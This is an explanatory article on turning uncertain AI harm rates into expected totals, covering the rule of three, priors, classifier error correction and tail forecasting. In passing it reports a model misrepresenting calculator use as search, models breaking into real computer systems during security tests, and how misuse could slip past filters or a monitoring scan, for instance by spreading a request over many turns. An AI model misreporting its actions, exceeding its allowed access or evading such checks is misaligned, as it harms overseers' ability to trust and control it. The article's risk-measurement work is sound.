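# Turning uncertain rates of harm from AI deployments into expected totals

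## What does an expected-harm estimate say?

An expected-harm estimate gives the average amount of harm that an AI system will do over a stated period or amount of use, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. The harm can be anything that an analyst can define and count, such as hospital visits after bad medical advice or dollars that criminals steal with a model's help. Analysts usually start from a rate, such as harmful answers per million conversations, and multiply it by the amount of use to get a total for a year or for the life of the product. The rate is hard to estimate because hardly anybody has used the system before release, and the most serious harms are so rare that even a large test may not produce one.

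Engineers developed much of this vocabulary for nuclear power plants in the 1970s, and analysts of floods, aviation and finance use versions of it.

### Who makes the estimates

AI developers make expected-harm estimates to help decide whether to release a model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes one method. Staff take recent conversations with an older model, remove the last answer from each, let the new model answer instead, and measure how often the new answers show an undesired behaviour. For one release, they tracked 20 such behaviours to predict whether each would become more or less common once the model was public, and how common it would be.

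Anthropic publishes broader judgements about catastrophe. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) considered the risk that actions a model takes on its own against its developer's intentions, called misaligned actions, would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. They rated this risk "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). These ratings are words rather than numbers, but the August report uses them to describe an expected total. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the report's definition of the risk as "the expected total unmitigated catastrophic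 harm" that misaligned behaviour in the covered models induces.

Outside evaluators check such claims. The nonprofit METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its finding of very low risk. Outside evaluators generally cannot see real user conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges on its alignment blog, so they often lack the best evidence about rates.

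Forecasters and risk modellers work less closely with the product. The organisation SaferAI wants estimates that a decision-maker can compare with a threshold, such as "an X% probability of more than $Y in damage per year". *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes SaferAI's procedure.

Regulators ask for estimates but don't insist on numbers. The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be (European Commission, *Article 3*). Developers of the most advanced models can use a voluntary code to comply with the Act. Under the code's *Safety & Security Chapter* (European Commission), signatories estimate both probability and severity before they place a model on the market. They can express these estimates as a word such as "moderate", a cell in a matrix, or a range of probabilities with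 a range of damage in euros. They then decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for possible errors.

### The formula and its units

Behind nearly all of these estimates stands one product:

expected total = exposure × harm rate × average severity

Exposure is the amount of use, the harm rate is how often a defined harm occurs per unit of that use, and severity is how much harm one event does. Suppose that people hold 500,000 conversations a day with a medical chatbot, that one conversation in two million leads to an injury, and that an injury costs $20,000 on average. (The figures are invented.) Over one year:

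- 500,000 conversations per day × 365 days = 182.5 million conversations
- 182.5 million conversations × 1 injury per 2 million conversations = 91.25 injuries
- 91.25 injuries × $20,000 per injury = $1.825 million

An analyst can check the arithmetic by tracking the units. Conversations cancel in the second line and injuries in the third, which leaves dollars for the year. If the analyst multiplied a rate per conversation by a number of users, the units would not cancel, which would show that the number of conversations per user was missing from the calculation.

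The harm rate in this example, one injury in two million conversations, is also very low. OpenAI says its simulation cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur less often than once in 200,000 messages, so somebody would have to infer this rate from other evidence.

Analysts often split the three factors further. For deliberate misuse, Murray and colleagues replace exposure with the number of people who might attempt an attack times the number of attempts each makes per year. They then multiply by the probability that an attempt succeeds and by the damage per success, which again gives dollars per year. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) calculates a similar product for each of several routes to harm and adds the results.

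An expected total may include harm that would have happened anyway. If 60 of the 91 injured people would have found the same bad advice on a website, the deployment added only 31 injuries, which is its marginal risk. Murray and colleagues first estimate each factor for a world where attackers use little or no AI, then estimate how much AI changes that factor.

### Rates, probabilities and counts

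The injury example gives a rate, which is easily mistaken for a probability. Half an injury per million conversations, a quarter of an injury per day and 91.25 injuries per year are the same rate in different units, at the same level of use. A rate has no upper limit, whereas a probability lies between 0 and 1 and applies to a particular statement, such as "at least one person will be injured tomorrow". The FAIR Institute's *How to think about likelihood, probability and frequency* makes the same distinction for business risk, where analysts use the word "likelihood" for both. A count is the number of injuries found afterwards, so it is always a whole number, such as 84 or 103, even when the expected total is 91.25.

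If a conversation can cause at most one injury, the expected number of injuries per conversation equals the probability that a conversation causes one. This is probably why people so easily use the word "probability" for a yearly total as well, even though a year can include more than one injury.

Murray and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours. They convert this to once in 114,155 aircraft-years by dividing a billion by the 8,760 hours in a year. With 1,000 aircraft in the air at every moment, the limit would allow one such failure about every 114 years, even though once in 114,155 aircraft-years sounds like "never".

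The expected total also differs from the chance of at least one event. Suppose a deployment has an expected total of 0.5 serious accidents per year. If accidents occur independently and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in a year is about 39%. If they instead occur only in batches of ten, each batch caused by a faulty update, and the chance of a faulty update is 5% a year, the expected total is still 0.5 but the chance of at least one accident is 5%. Calculating the chance of at least one event therefore requires knowing how the events cluster. The expected total alone gives only an upper limit, because that chance can never exceed the expected number of events.

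### Risk as a list of scenarios

Much of the later literature builds on the definition of risk that Kaplan and Garrick gave in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981). They say a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Each answer is a triplet of a scenario, its probability and its damage, and the risk is the whole set of triplets. Here is an invented set for an AI product, which assumes that at most one of the scenarios occurs in a year.

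| Scenario | Probability in one year | Damage | Probability of this much damage or more | Contribution to expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 20% | $100,000 | 22.1% | $20,000 |
| Serious | 2% | $5 million | 2.1% | $100,000 |
| Severe | 0.1% | $200 million | 0.1% | $200,000 |

The fourth column adds the probabilities from the bottom up. Plotting it against damage gives what Kaplan and Garrick call the risk curve. The last column adds up to an expected total of $320,000 per year, but no single year will have that amount of damage. Damage is zero in about 78% of years, and most of the expected total comes from a scenario with a one-in-a-thousand chance.

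Kaplan and Garrick thought it misleading to define risk as probability *times* consequence, because multiplication equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. They preferred probability *and* consequence, and wrote that "a single number is not a big enough concept" to communicate the idea of risk. An engineering textbook, TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, uses the expected value as its main definition but recommends presenting the curve alongside it, because a reader cannot tell from the expected value whether it comes from many small losses or a few large ones. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, adds that the expected value is insufficient for a risk-averse decision-maker, who gives extra weight to the extremes.

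Any list of scenarios can be criticized as incomplete. Critics of a 1975 study of reactor safety, for example, worried about accidents that nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick answered by adding an "other" category to the list and asking what probability to assign it. There is always some evidence for this, because no unlisted scenario has happened in the years of experience so far. This is a reasonable answer for reactors with a long operating record, but a new AI model has a short record, which provides little evidence about the probability of "other".

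### Chance variation and uncertainty about the rate

The table above treats the 2% figure as known. Kaplan and Garrick addressed this problem in a second version of their definition, which distinguishes frequency from probability. In their usage, a frequency is the result of repeating something many times, even if only in a thought experiment. Here it is the share of years in which the serious scenario would occur if the same deployment were run in a great many identical years. A probability is a measure of what somebody knows. Since nobody has run the experiment, the analyst does not know the frequency, but she can put a probability distribution over its possible values. Kaplan and Garrick called this format "probability of frequency". It replaces the single probability in each triplet with a distribution, and the single risk curve with a family of curves. An analyst can then say, for example,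 that she is 90% confident that damage of $5 million or more occurs in no more than 4% of years.

Aleatory uncertainty is the chance variation that would remain if the true rate were known. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the rate itself. Paté-Cornell illustrates the difference with a die. If the die is known to be balanced, each face has a probability of 1/6 and only the outcome of the throw is uncertain. If the die may be loaded, the probabilities are uncertain too.

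If a coin lands heads either 30% or 70% of the time, and the two rates are equally likely, the chance of heads on a single toss is their average, 50%. Any bet on that toss has the same odds as a bet on a fair coin. Kaplan and Garrick give the general rule that the probability for the next trial is the mean of the distribution over the frequency.

For 100 tosses the expected number of heads is 50 with either coin, but the outcomes are very different. A fair coin gives between 40 and 60 heads about 96% of the time. The unknown coin does so about 2% of the time, because it will produce either about 30 heads or about 70. The variance, the usual measure of spread, shows where the difference comes from. For *n* tosses of a coin with unknown bias *b* it is

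variance = *n* × average of *b*(1 − *b*) + *n*² × variance of *b*

The first term is chance variation and the second is uncertainty about the bias. With one toss they are 0.21 and 0.04, which add up to 0.25, the variance of a fair coin. With 100 tosses they are 21 and 400. The second term grows with the square of the number of tosses, so in a long series it is much larger than the first.

An AI deployment involves a very long series of interactions. If the chatbot's injury rate is 0.5 per million conversations and injuries are independent, chance variation gives a 90% interval of roughly 76 to 107 injuries in the year. If the rate is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9 per million, the expected total is still 91.25, but the year's actual total will be near either 18 or 164.

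Evidence reduces only one of the two uncertainties, the one about the coin's bias. If eight of the first ten tosses are heads, the 70% coin becomes about 160 times as probable as the other, but the result of the next toss is still uncertain.

An estimated rate can be wrong by a factor of about 20, as one forecast from OpenAI was. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast that a model would show "calculator hacking" (using a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search) in 1.7 of every 100,000 turns of conversation. The rate after release was 35.2. At an illustrative ten million turns a day, the forecast implies 170 incidents daily, and the actual rate implies 3,520. This was their largest error for that model; across several releases, the median error was a factor of 1.5. They attribute the error mainly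 to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Sampling error contributed little, so a larger sample from the same simulation would have given a similarly wrong estimate with less apparent uncertainty.

A published interval may cover only some of the uncertainty, so it helps to check which kind it includes. The experts whom Murray and colleagues consult give intervals for their own uncertainty about each factor, and these leave out chance variation from year to year.

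### When the factors move together

The basic formula multiplies averages, and this is safe if the factors are independent, meaning that knowledge of one tells nothing about the others. Suppose there are two equally likely futures for a product, and use and harm rate rise together:

- Light use: 1 million conversations at 1 harm per million = 1 harm. Heavy use: 9 million at 9 per million = 81 harms. True average: 41.
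- Average use of 5 million × average rate of 5 per million = 25.

The product of the averages, 25, is too low by 16, the covariance of the two factors. If heavy use coincides with the low rate instead, each future has 9 harms, and the same product is 16 too high.

Cox (2008) raised this objection to a formula that American agencies used to set priorities for protection against terrorism, risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. The formula does not adjust for correlations among its components. In *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets*, Cox (2012) noted that many commercial risk-management products had such formulas built in, including exposure × probability × consequence.

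There are good reasons to expect correlation in AI deployments. A model that becomes popular attracts new kinds of users, who may run into trouble more often than the first users did. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) gives an example from the security of AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf. It multiplies the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by its "blast radius", the records, accounts or dollars within reach. Severity depends partly on whether someone notices and can undo the damage. A capable attacker hides the traces and tries to act faster than the damage can be repaired, so recovery becomes less likely in the cases where the damage is largest.

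The remedy is to multiply use by harm rate within each future, as in the first line of the example, and then average the results, weighting each future by its probability. For a chain of events, Paté-Cornell gives the corresponding rule, which is to multiply the probability of the first event by the probability of the second *given* the first. A Monte Carlo simulation draws a random value for each uncertain factor, multiplies the values, and repeats this many thousands of times. If it draws use and harm rate separately, the average of its results will settle at 25, and running it longer will not correct this.

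## How is a harm rate estimated when tests show few harms or none?

Suppose an evaluator runs 3,000 test conversations with a chatbot and finds no harm in any of them. The observed rate is zero, so the expected total is also zero, however much the chatbot is used. Three conversations with no harm would have given the same result, because the observed rate doesn't reflect the size of the test. The evaluator can instead calculate an upper bound on the rate, or average over all the rates that could have produced a test with no harm.

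### The rule of three

If each conversation independently has a probability *p* of causing harm, then all *n* conversations are harmless with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a test of 3,000 conversations comes out clean about 5% of the time, and at higher rates it does so less often. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean test has a chance of exactly 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

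*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives this formula for small medical trials, where zero side effects is a common result. For 3,000 conversations it gives 0.0998%. There is also a shortcut. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. This is the rule of three, and here it gives 0.1%. *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, whose 1983 paper had the title *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

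If the chatbot will hold 10 million conversations a day, a harm rate of 0.1% means 10,000 harms a day, which the clean test cannot rule out. To lower the bound to one harm a day, the evaluator would need 30 million test conversations without a harm.

The "95%" describes how the method performs over many tests. If the true rate is above the 0.1% bound, at least 95% of tests of this size will show at least one harm. This does not mean the rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.1%, because that probability also depends on how plausible high rates were before the test.

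Clopper and Pearson published the general method in 1934. Their upper bound after *x* harms is the rate at which a test would find *x* or fewer harms only 5% of the time. For zero harms, this reduces to the formula above. One harm in 3,000 conversations gives a bound of 0.16%, and two give 0.21%. Statistical software often reports a two-sided 95% interval, which allows up to a 2.5% chance of error at each end. The upper limit after a test with no harms is then about 3.7/*n*, or 12,300 harms a day in this example, so evaluators should state which bound they used.

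*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI, applies the exact bound to a much smaller test. An automated evaluator raised no false alarms on 20 components that contained no real signal. The upper limit on its false-alarm rate is 13.9%, which passed because it was below the 20% tolerance set in advance. The paper notes that this result holds only for components like the ones sampled and does not show that the evaluator never raises false alarms.

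The bound also depends on the 3,000 conversations being independent. If the evaluator wrote 100 prompts and collected 30 answers to each, and if harm depends mostly on the prompt, she has effectively tested about 100 independent cases. The bound is then near 3%, or 300,000 harms a day.

The estimate also depends heavily on what counts as a harm. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates the expected number of failures in deployment under three definitions. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, the next adds all other answers given when the model should have refused, and the broadest adds gibberish. A model can have no recorded failures under the narrowest definition but many under the broadest.

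### From an upper bound to an expected value

The formula for an expected total needs the average rate, and an upper bound is not an average. To calculate an average, the evaluator needs a prior, a probability distribution that describes her beliefs about the rate before the test. A Beta distribution is convenient for this. Beta(*a*, *b*) has a density proportional to *p*^(*a*−1) × (1 − *p*)^(*b*−1), and its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*). A clean test multiplies the density by (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which turns Beta(*a*, *b*) into Beta(*a*, *b* + *n*). The mean after the test is therefore

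expected rate = *a* / (*a* + *b* + *n*)

When *n* is large, this is roughly *a*/*n*, so *a* works like the number of imaginary harms the evaluator adds to the zero she observed. The table applies three priors to the same clean test of 3,000 conversations, again assuming 10 million conversations a day.

| Prior | Expected harms per day before the test | Chance of a clean test under this prior | Expected harms per day after the test |
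|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 5,000,000 | 0.03% | 3,331 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 5,000,000 | 1% | 1,666 |
| Beta(0.01, 1) | 99,000 | 92% | 33 |

The uniform prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. Laplace used it in the 18th century to calculate the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow. Jeffreys' prior puts more weight near 0% and 100%. Statisticians like it as a default because it leads to the same conclusions whether they work with the rate or a transformation of it, such as the odds. Beta(0.01, 1) puts nearly all its weight on extremely low rates.

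The highest estimate is a hundred times the lowest, entirely because of the difference in *a*. If the test had found one harm, the three estimates would have been 6,662, 4,998 and 3,366 harms a day, which differ by a factor of about two. The choice of prior therefore matters most when the test finds no harms, which is also when a developer is most likely to cite the test as reassurance.

Under the uniform prior, the 95th percentile after the test is about 9,980 harms a day, almost the same as the rule of three gives. The average is a third of that, so an evaluator who used the 95th percentile as her expected rate would overstate the expected total threefold. Under Beta(0.01, 1), the average is 33 harms a day, higher than the 95th percentile of 11, because the remaining 5% of the probability includes some far higher rates.

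The same confusion occurs in drug regulation. Some side effects are discovered only after a drug is on the market, when there is no reliable count of patients. Official guidance tells companies to use the rule of three to assign these side effects a frequency. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that this can make a side effect that no trial observed look more common than it is. For example, in a trial of 300 patients, the rule gives a frequency of 1% for every side effect that did not occur.

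### How to defend a prior

A prior can be checked against what people expected of the test. The uniform prior gives only a 1 in 3,001 chance that a test of 3,000 conversations finds no harms. A developer who had trained the model to avoid the harm and expected a clean result did not hold that prior. Beta(0.01, 1) passes this check, but it also gives an 81% probability that the rate is below one in a billion. An evaluator would need a good reason to believe that before seeing any data, beyond liking the low estimate it produces.

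Records of earlier models are a better basis. Suppose the previous version caused this harm in 1 of every 100,000 conversations. The evaluator could choose Beta(0.5, 50,000), which has that rate as its mean and implies 100 harms a day. After the clean test, the estimate falls to 94 a day. The test changes the estimate little because 3,000 conversations would probably have been clean at that rate.

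If she doubts that the new model resembles the old one, she can keep the prior's mean but weaken the prior, for example to Beta(0.05, 5,000). The estimate after the test then falls further, to 62 harms a day, because the test data have more influence when the prior is weaker. This may surprise someone who expected doubt about the old record to raise the estimate. If she fears that the new model is worse, she has to raise the prior's mean as well.

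A prior should not give a probability of 100% to a rate of exactly zero, because no number of observed harms could then change the estimate. The statistician Dennis Lindley called this Cromwell's rule. When there is too little evidence to justify any one prior, the evaluator can publish the results under several, as in the table. If a release would be acceptable at 33 harms a day but not at 3,331, the test was too small to determine whether the release is acceptable.

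### Why testing cannot prove very low rates

Software engineers faced this problem when computers began to fly aircraft. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) argues that no realistic amount of testing can establish the failure rates that aviation demands. By the rule of three, showing that software meets the limit of one failure per billion flight hours takes three billion hours of testing without a failure. That is about 342,000 years for one copy of the software, or 342 years for a thousand copies running at once.

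Butler and Finelli also rejected the shortcut of having separate teams write several versions of a program, running them together, and multiplying the versions' failure probabilities. The multiplication is valid only if the versions fail independently, and showing that they do would take as much testing as the shortcut was meant to avoid.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion using priors in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that, without strong evidence from elsewhere, a program that has run for some period without failure has only about an even chance of running for another period of the same length without failure. Under a uniform prior, after the chatbot has had 3,000 clean conversations, the chance that the next 3,000 are also clean is 50%, and the chance that a whole day of 10 million is clean is 0.03%. Littlewood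 and Strigini also considered other kinds of evidence, such as the quality of the development process, but did not think it could make up for so large a shortfall in testing.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report on self-driving cars, is the best-known later version. It uses the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as its benchmark. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars have no higher a death rate, a company would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

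Fleets have since grown far beyond 100 cars. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reported 127 million miles without a human driver through September 2025, and its fleet has kept growing. That distance is a little under half of Kalra and Paddock's lower figure of 275 million miles, which applies only to a record without deaths. A single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Waymo has also changed its software many times. An analyst who pools all its miles into one test has to assume that the newest version is at least as safe as the ones that drove most of them.

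Chatbots accumulate exposure much faster than aircraft or cars. A product with 10 million conversations a day passes three billion in 300 days, which would be enough to bound a rate of one in a billion. But developers often replace a model before the 300 days are over, and the calculation works only if somebody notices every harm. Before release, the evaluator has only a test of a few thousand or perhaps a few million conversations, and extrapolating from milder behaviour to rarer behaviour also requires assumptions.

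### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends that when a study reports no adverse events, reviewers ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied, and for how long. The rule of three deals only with the number studied. For AI systems, thoroughness mostly depends on a classifier, often another language model, because people cannot read millions of conversations. The classifier's sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless ones that it does not flag.

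Suppose the true rate is 1 in 10,000, sensitivity is 90% and specificity is 99.9%. In a day of 10 million conversations:

- 1,000 harmful conversations × 90% = 900 correct flags
- 9,999,000 harmless conversations × 0.1% = 9,999 false flags
- Total = 10,899 flags

An evaluator who counted every flag as a harm would report about eleven times as many harms as actually occurred. Only 8% of the flags are real, even though the classifier is right about 99.9% of conversations. In the test of 3,000 conversations, the same classifier would raise about three false flags on average, so even a model that never did any harm would usually be flagged at least once.

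Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, for medical screening. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that grade other models. The share of conversations that the classifier flags is the sum of correct and false flags:

flag rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

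true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the numbers above, this is 0.0000899 / 0.899, or 1 in 10,000, which is the correct rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the same correction. It also adds a confidence interval, because in practice evaluators estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a sample of conversations that people have labelled.

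For rare harms, that sample has to be very large, which is a serious obstacle. In the example, the correction subtracts a false-flag rate of 0.1% from a flag rate of 0.109%, so a small error in the false-flag rate causes a proportionally much larger error in the difference. If people label 10,000 harmless conversations, the classifier will wrongly flag about ten of them, but it could easily flag seven or thirteen by chance. The corrected estimate would be about 4,300 harms a day with seven false flags and about −2,300 with thirteen. People would have to label about 10 million harmless conversations to get an estimate within about 10% of the true answer.

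Negative rates occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used an AI judge to check whether items recommended by language models exist in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the judge's specificity was estimated from three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a classifier to find similar comments in reviews of scientific papers, sets negative corrected rates to zero. The classifier's specificity was 91 out of 94, so this happens whenever it flags fewer than 3.2% of pairs. This is a sensible way to avoid negative rates, but the resulting zero is no better an estimate than 0 in 3,000. The paper also notes that the correction assumes constant error rates across all 65,704 pairs. This assumption is doubtful in an AI deployment because real users write differently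 from the people who produced the calibration set.

The correction also fails when the classifier is hardly better than chance. The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is then close to zero. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), this makes the estimate unstable and can widen its interval sharply.

The correction cannot recover a true rate from a classifier that never flags anything, because such a classifier reports zero however many defects there are. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) make this point in *Catching One in Five*, which studied an agent that takes food and drink orders and the automatic check that decides whether each conversation passed. The check flagged none of 100 conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the AI judge behind the check wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125.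 But the check used neither these notes nor the judge's scores, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not respond, or broke a hard-coded rule.

When harms are rare, it is usually more efficient to have people read the flagged conversations. If staff read 500 of the 10,899 at random, they will find about 41 real harms. That implies roughly 900 correct flags in total, and dividing by the sensitivity of 90% gives 1,000 harms, with a typical sampling error of about 15%. The 500 readings are therefore nearly as useful as 10 million labels. However, they leave out the harms that the classifier missed, so the evaluator still has to know its sensitivity. A test that finds no harms needs the same adjustment. If the classifier catches only a share *s* of harms, the rule of three becomes 3/(*s* × *n*). At 90% sensitivity the chatbot's bound rises from 10,000 to 11,100 harms a day,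 and at the 22% that Zhang and colleagues measured in one batch it rises to 45,000.

### The 133 million unfiltered exchanges

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a case in which the harm estimate depends almost entirely on the sensitivity of the monitoring. Its classifiers, which block requests for help with biological weapons, did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where outside contractors converse with its models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of alerts, so the platforms would have recorded zero alerts for those eleven months whatever the contractors typed.

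Anthropic later had its model Claude Sonnet 5 scan everything the contractors had written, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* and The Next Web both report that 757 of these came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to draw out harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that could serve both legitimate and harmful ends, but no clearly concerning misuse.

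The scan covered all 133 million exchanges, so an estimate of how much misuse occurred on these platforms has no sampling error. The rule of three, which would give an upper bound of 3 in 133 million, or one case of misuse per 44 million exchanges, is therefore not needed for that estimate. But the scan may have missed some cases. If it catches each case independently with probability *s*, its sensitivity, it misses all of *K* cases with probability (1 − *s*)^*K*. At a sensitivity of 90%, it would miss both of two cases only 1% of the time. The chance of missing every case stays above 5% for up to four cases at a sensitivity of 50%, and for up to thirteen at 20%.

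The Next Web reports no sensitivity for the scan. A classifier that wrongly flagged one exchange in a thousand would have produced about 133,000 flags. This scan produced far fewer, so it must be very selective, which usually means that it misses more. Anthropic could use its own red-teaming to estimate how well the scan detects openly harmful requests, by calculating the share of the testers' harmful requests that it flagged. The scan would probably do worse with someone who was trying to look harmless. The judge that Zhang and colleagues studied mostly failed on problems visible only by comparing several turns of a conversation, and a careful person might spread a harmful request over many turns.

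The red-teaming transcripts are also a weak point in the review. Even if the 30 were a random sample of the 378 that contractors produced, and none of the 30 were concerning, up to 34 of the 378 could be, at 95% confidence. A malicious contractor's requests would have looked like part of the job, and Anthropic wrote that a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors before April 2026. The Next Web adds that a red-teaming role would have been enough.

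This review is even harder to use for estimating how often the public would misuse an unfiltered model. Misuse depends on the person, so the relevant sample size is closer to the 50,000 contractors than to the 133 million exchanges. With perfect detection, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 6 misusers per 100,000 people, or 6,000 in a product with 100 million users. If the scan would detect only half of misusers, the bound doubles to 12,000.

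Even these figures treat the contractors as a random sample of users, which they were not. They were doing paid work, and most presumably did not know the filters were off. Many vendors had screening too weak to stop even unsophisticated bad actors, so the contractors were not an especially trustworthy group either. But a publicly known way around the filters would attract people looking for one, and we can't learn much about how many would come from a gap that hardly anybody knew about. The review is fairly good evidence that open, repeated misuse did not happen on these platforms. It is weak evidence about subtle misuse there, and weaker still about what would happen if the public had the same access.

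Anthropic concluded that the gap very probably did not raise the risk in the real world, partly because most of the conversations were short. This argument does not depend on the scan. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that someone stuck on a single step might need only one conversation to get past it. Anthropic also wrote that the discovery makes other, similar problems more likely, and thezvi agrees that this is a concern and considers it the right thing to worry about most.

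In July 2026 Anthropic reported that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during security tests. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the scan had left out, from tests that also had internet access. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding all four is a small test of the search's sensitivity, the share of real incidents it detects. A search with a sensitivity below 47% would have had less than a 5% chance of finding all four, so the 95% lower bound is 0.05^(1/4), or 47%. The test is weaker still because staff already knew about all four when they widened the search.

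## Can a small test forecast a deployment of millions of conversations?

The rule of three uses only the number of test conversations and the number of harms. A test with no harms can contain more information, because some questions may have come much closer than others to producing a harmful answer. An evaluator who measures how close each question came may be able to forecast the harm from a far larger set of questions.

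A small test is a poor guide to a large deployment when rare queries cause most of the harm. Suppose that one query in 100,000 makes a chatbot misbehave half the time, and that any other query does so once in a billion tries. A deployment of 10 million queries will include about 100 of the risky ones, which cause an expected 50 harms, while the rest cause an expected 0.01. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of including no risky query, in which case the evaluator measures an average rate of one in a billion and expects 0.01 harms. In the other 1% of tests, she finds a risky query and expects about 5,000 harms. Her estimate is correct when averaged over many such tests, but no single test gives an answer near 50.

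### Elicitation probability and three measures of risk

A query's elicitation probability is the chance that the model shows the unwanted behaviour when it answers the query once. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so this chance is often small but not zero. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, on 313 harmful requests. The model's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but 74% of them produced at least one harmful answer when the model answered each request 10,000 times.

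Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use elicitation probabilities to define three measures of the risk from *n* deployment queries:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the *n* queries.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one query produces the behaviour when the model answers each query once. If *p*ᵢ is the elicitation probability of query *i*, it equals 1 − ∏(1 − *p*ᵢ), where ∏ means multiplying over all the queries.

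Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harm, whereas the expected total is the sum of each query's probability of harm, *p*ᵢ. If 10,000 queries each have a probability of 1 in 10,000, the expected total is one harm and the aggregate risk is 63%. If two of the queries have a probability of 50% and the others zero, the expected total is still one, but the aggregate risk is 75%. Equal probabilities give the lowest aggregate risk for a given expected total. Angell and colleagues confuse the two measures in a footnote about a million daily queries, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. They set the chance of at least one harmful output equal to the expected total of one, but that chance is 63%.

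Those figures are for a known list of queries. If future queries are drawn independently from some population, both the expected total and the chance of at least one harm depend only on the population's average elicitation probability. But most of this average can come from queries too rare to appear in a small test.

### Extrapolating from the ten riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues estimate the missing part by extrapolation. They convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), using natural logarithms. They then take the ten highest scores in the test and estimate each one's survival probability, which is the share of all queries that would score higher. In a test of 1,000 queries, this is about 1 in 1,000 for the highest score and 1 in 100 for the tenth. They fit a straight line to the logarithm of the survival probability against the score and extend it to rarer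 queries.

In the invented example below, every tenfold increase in the number of queries adds 0.405 to the score.

| One query in … | has at least this score | and this elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 0.0001% | test |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.01% | test |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.2% | line |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1.7% | line |
| 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 6.5% | line |

The forecast of worst-query risk for a million queries is therefore 6.5%. For a threshold of 1.7%, the behaviour frequency is 1 in 100,000. To forecast aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues draw a random elicitation probability for each deployment query. They draw it from the test results if the query is of a common kind, and from the line if the query is rarer than anything in the test. They then combine the draws using the formula above.

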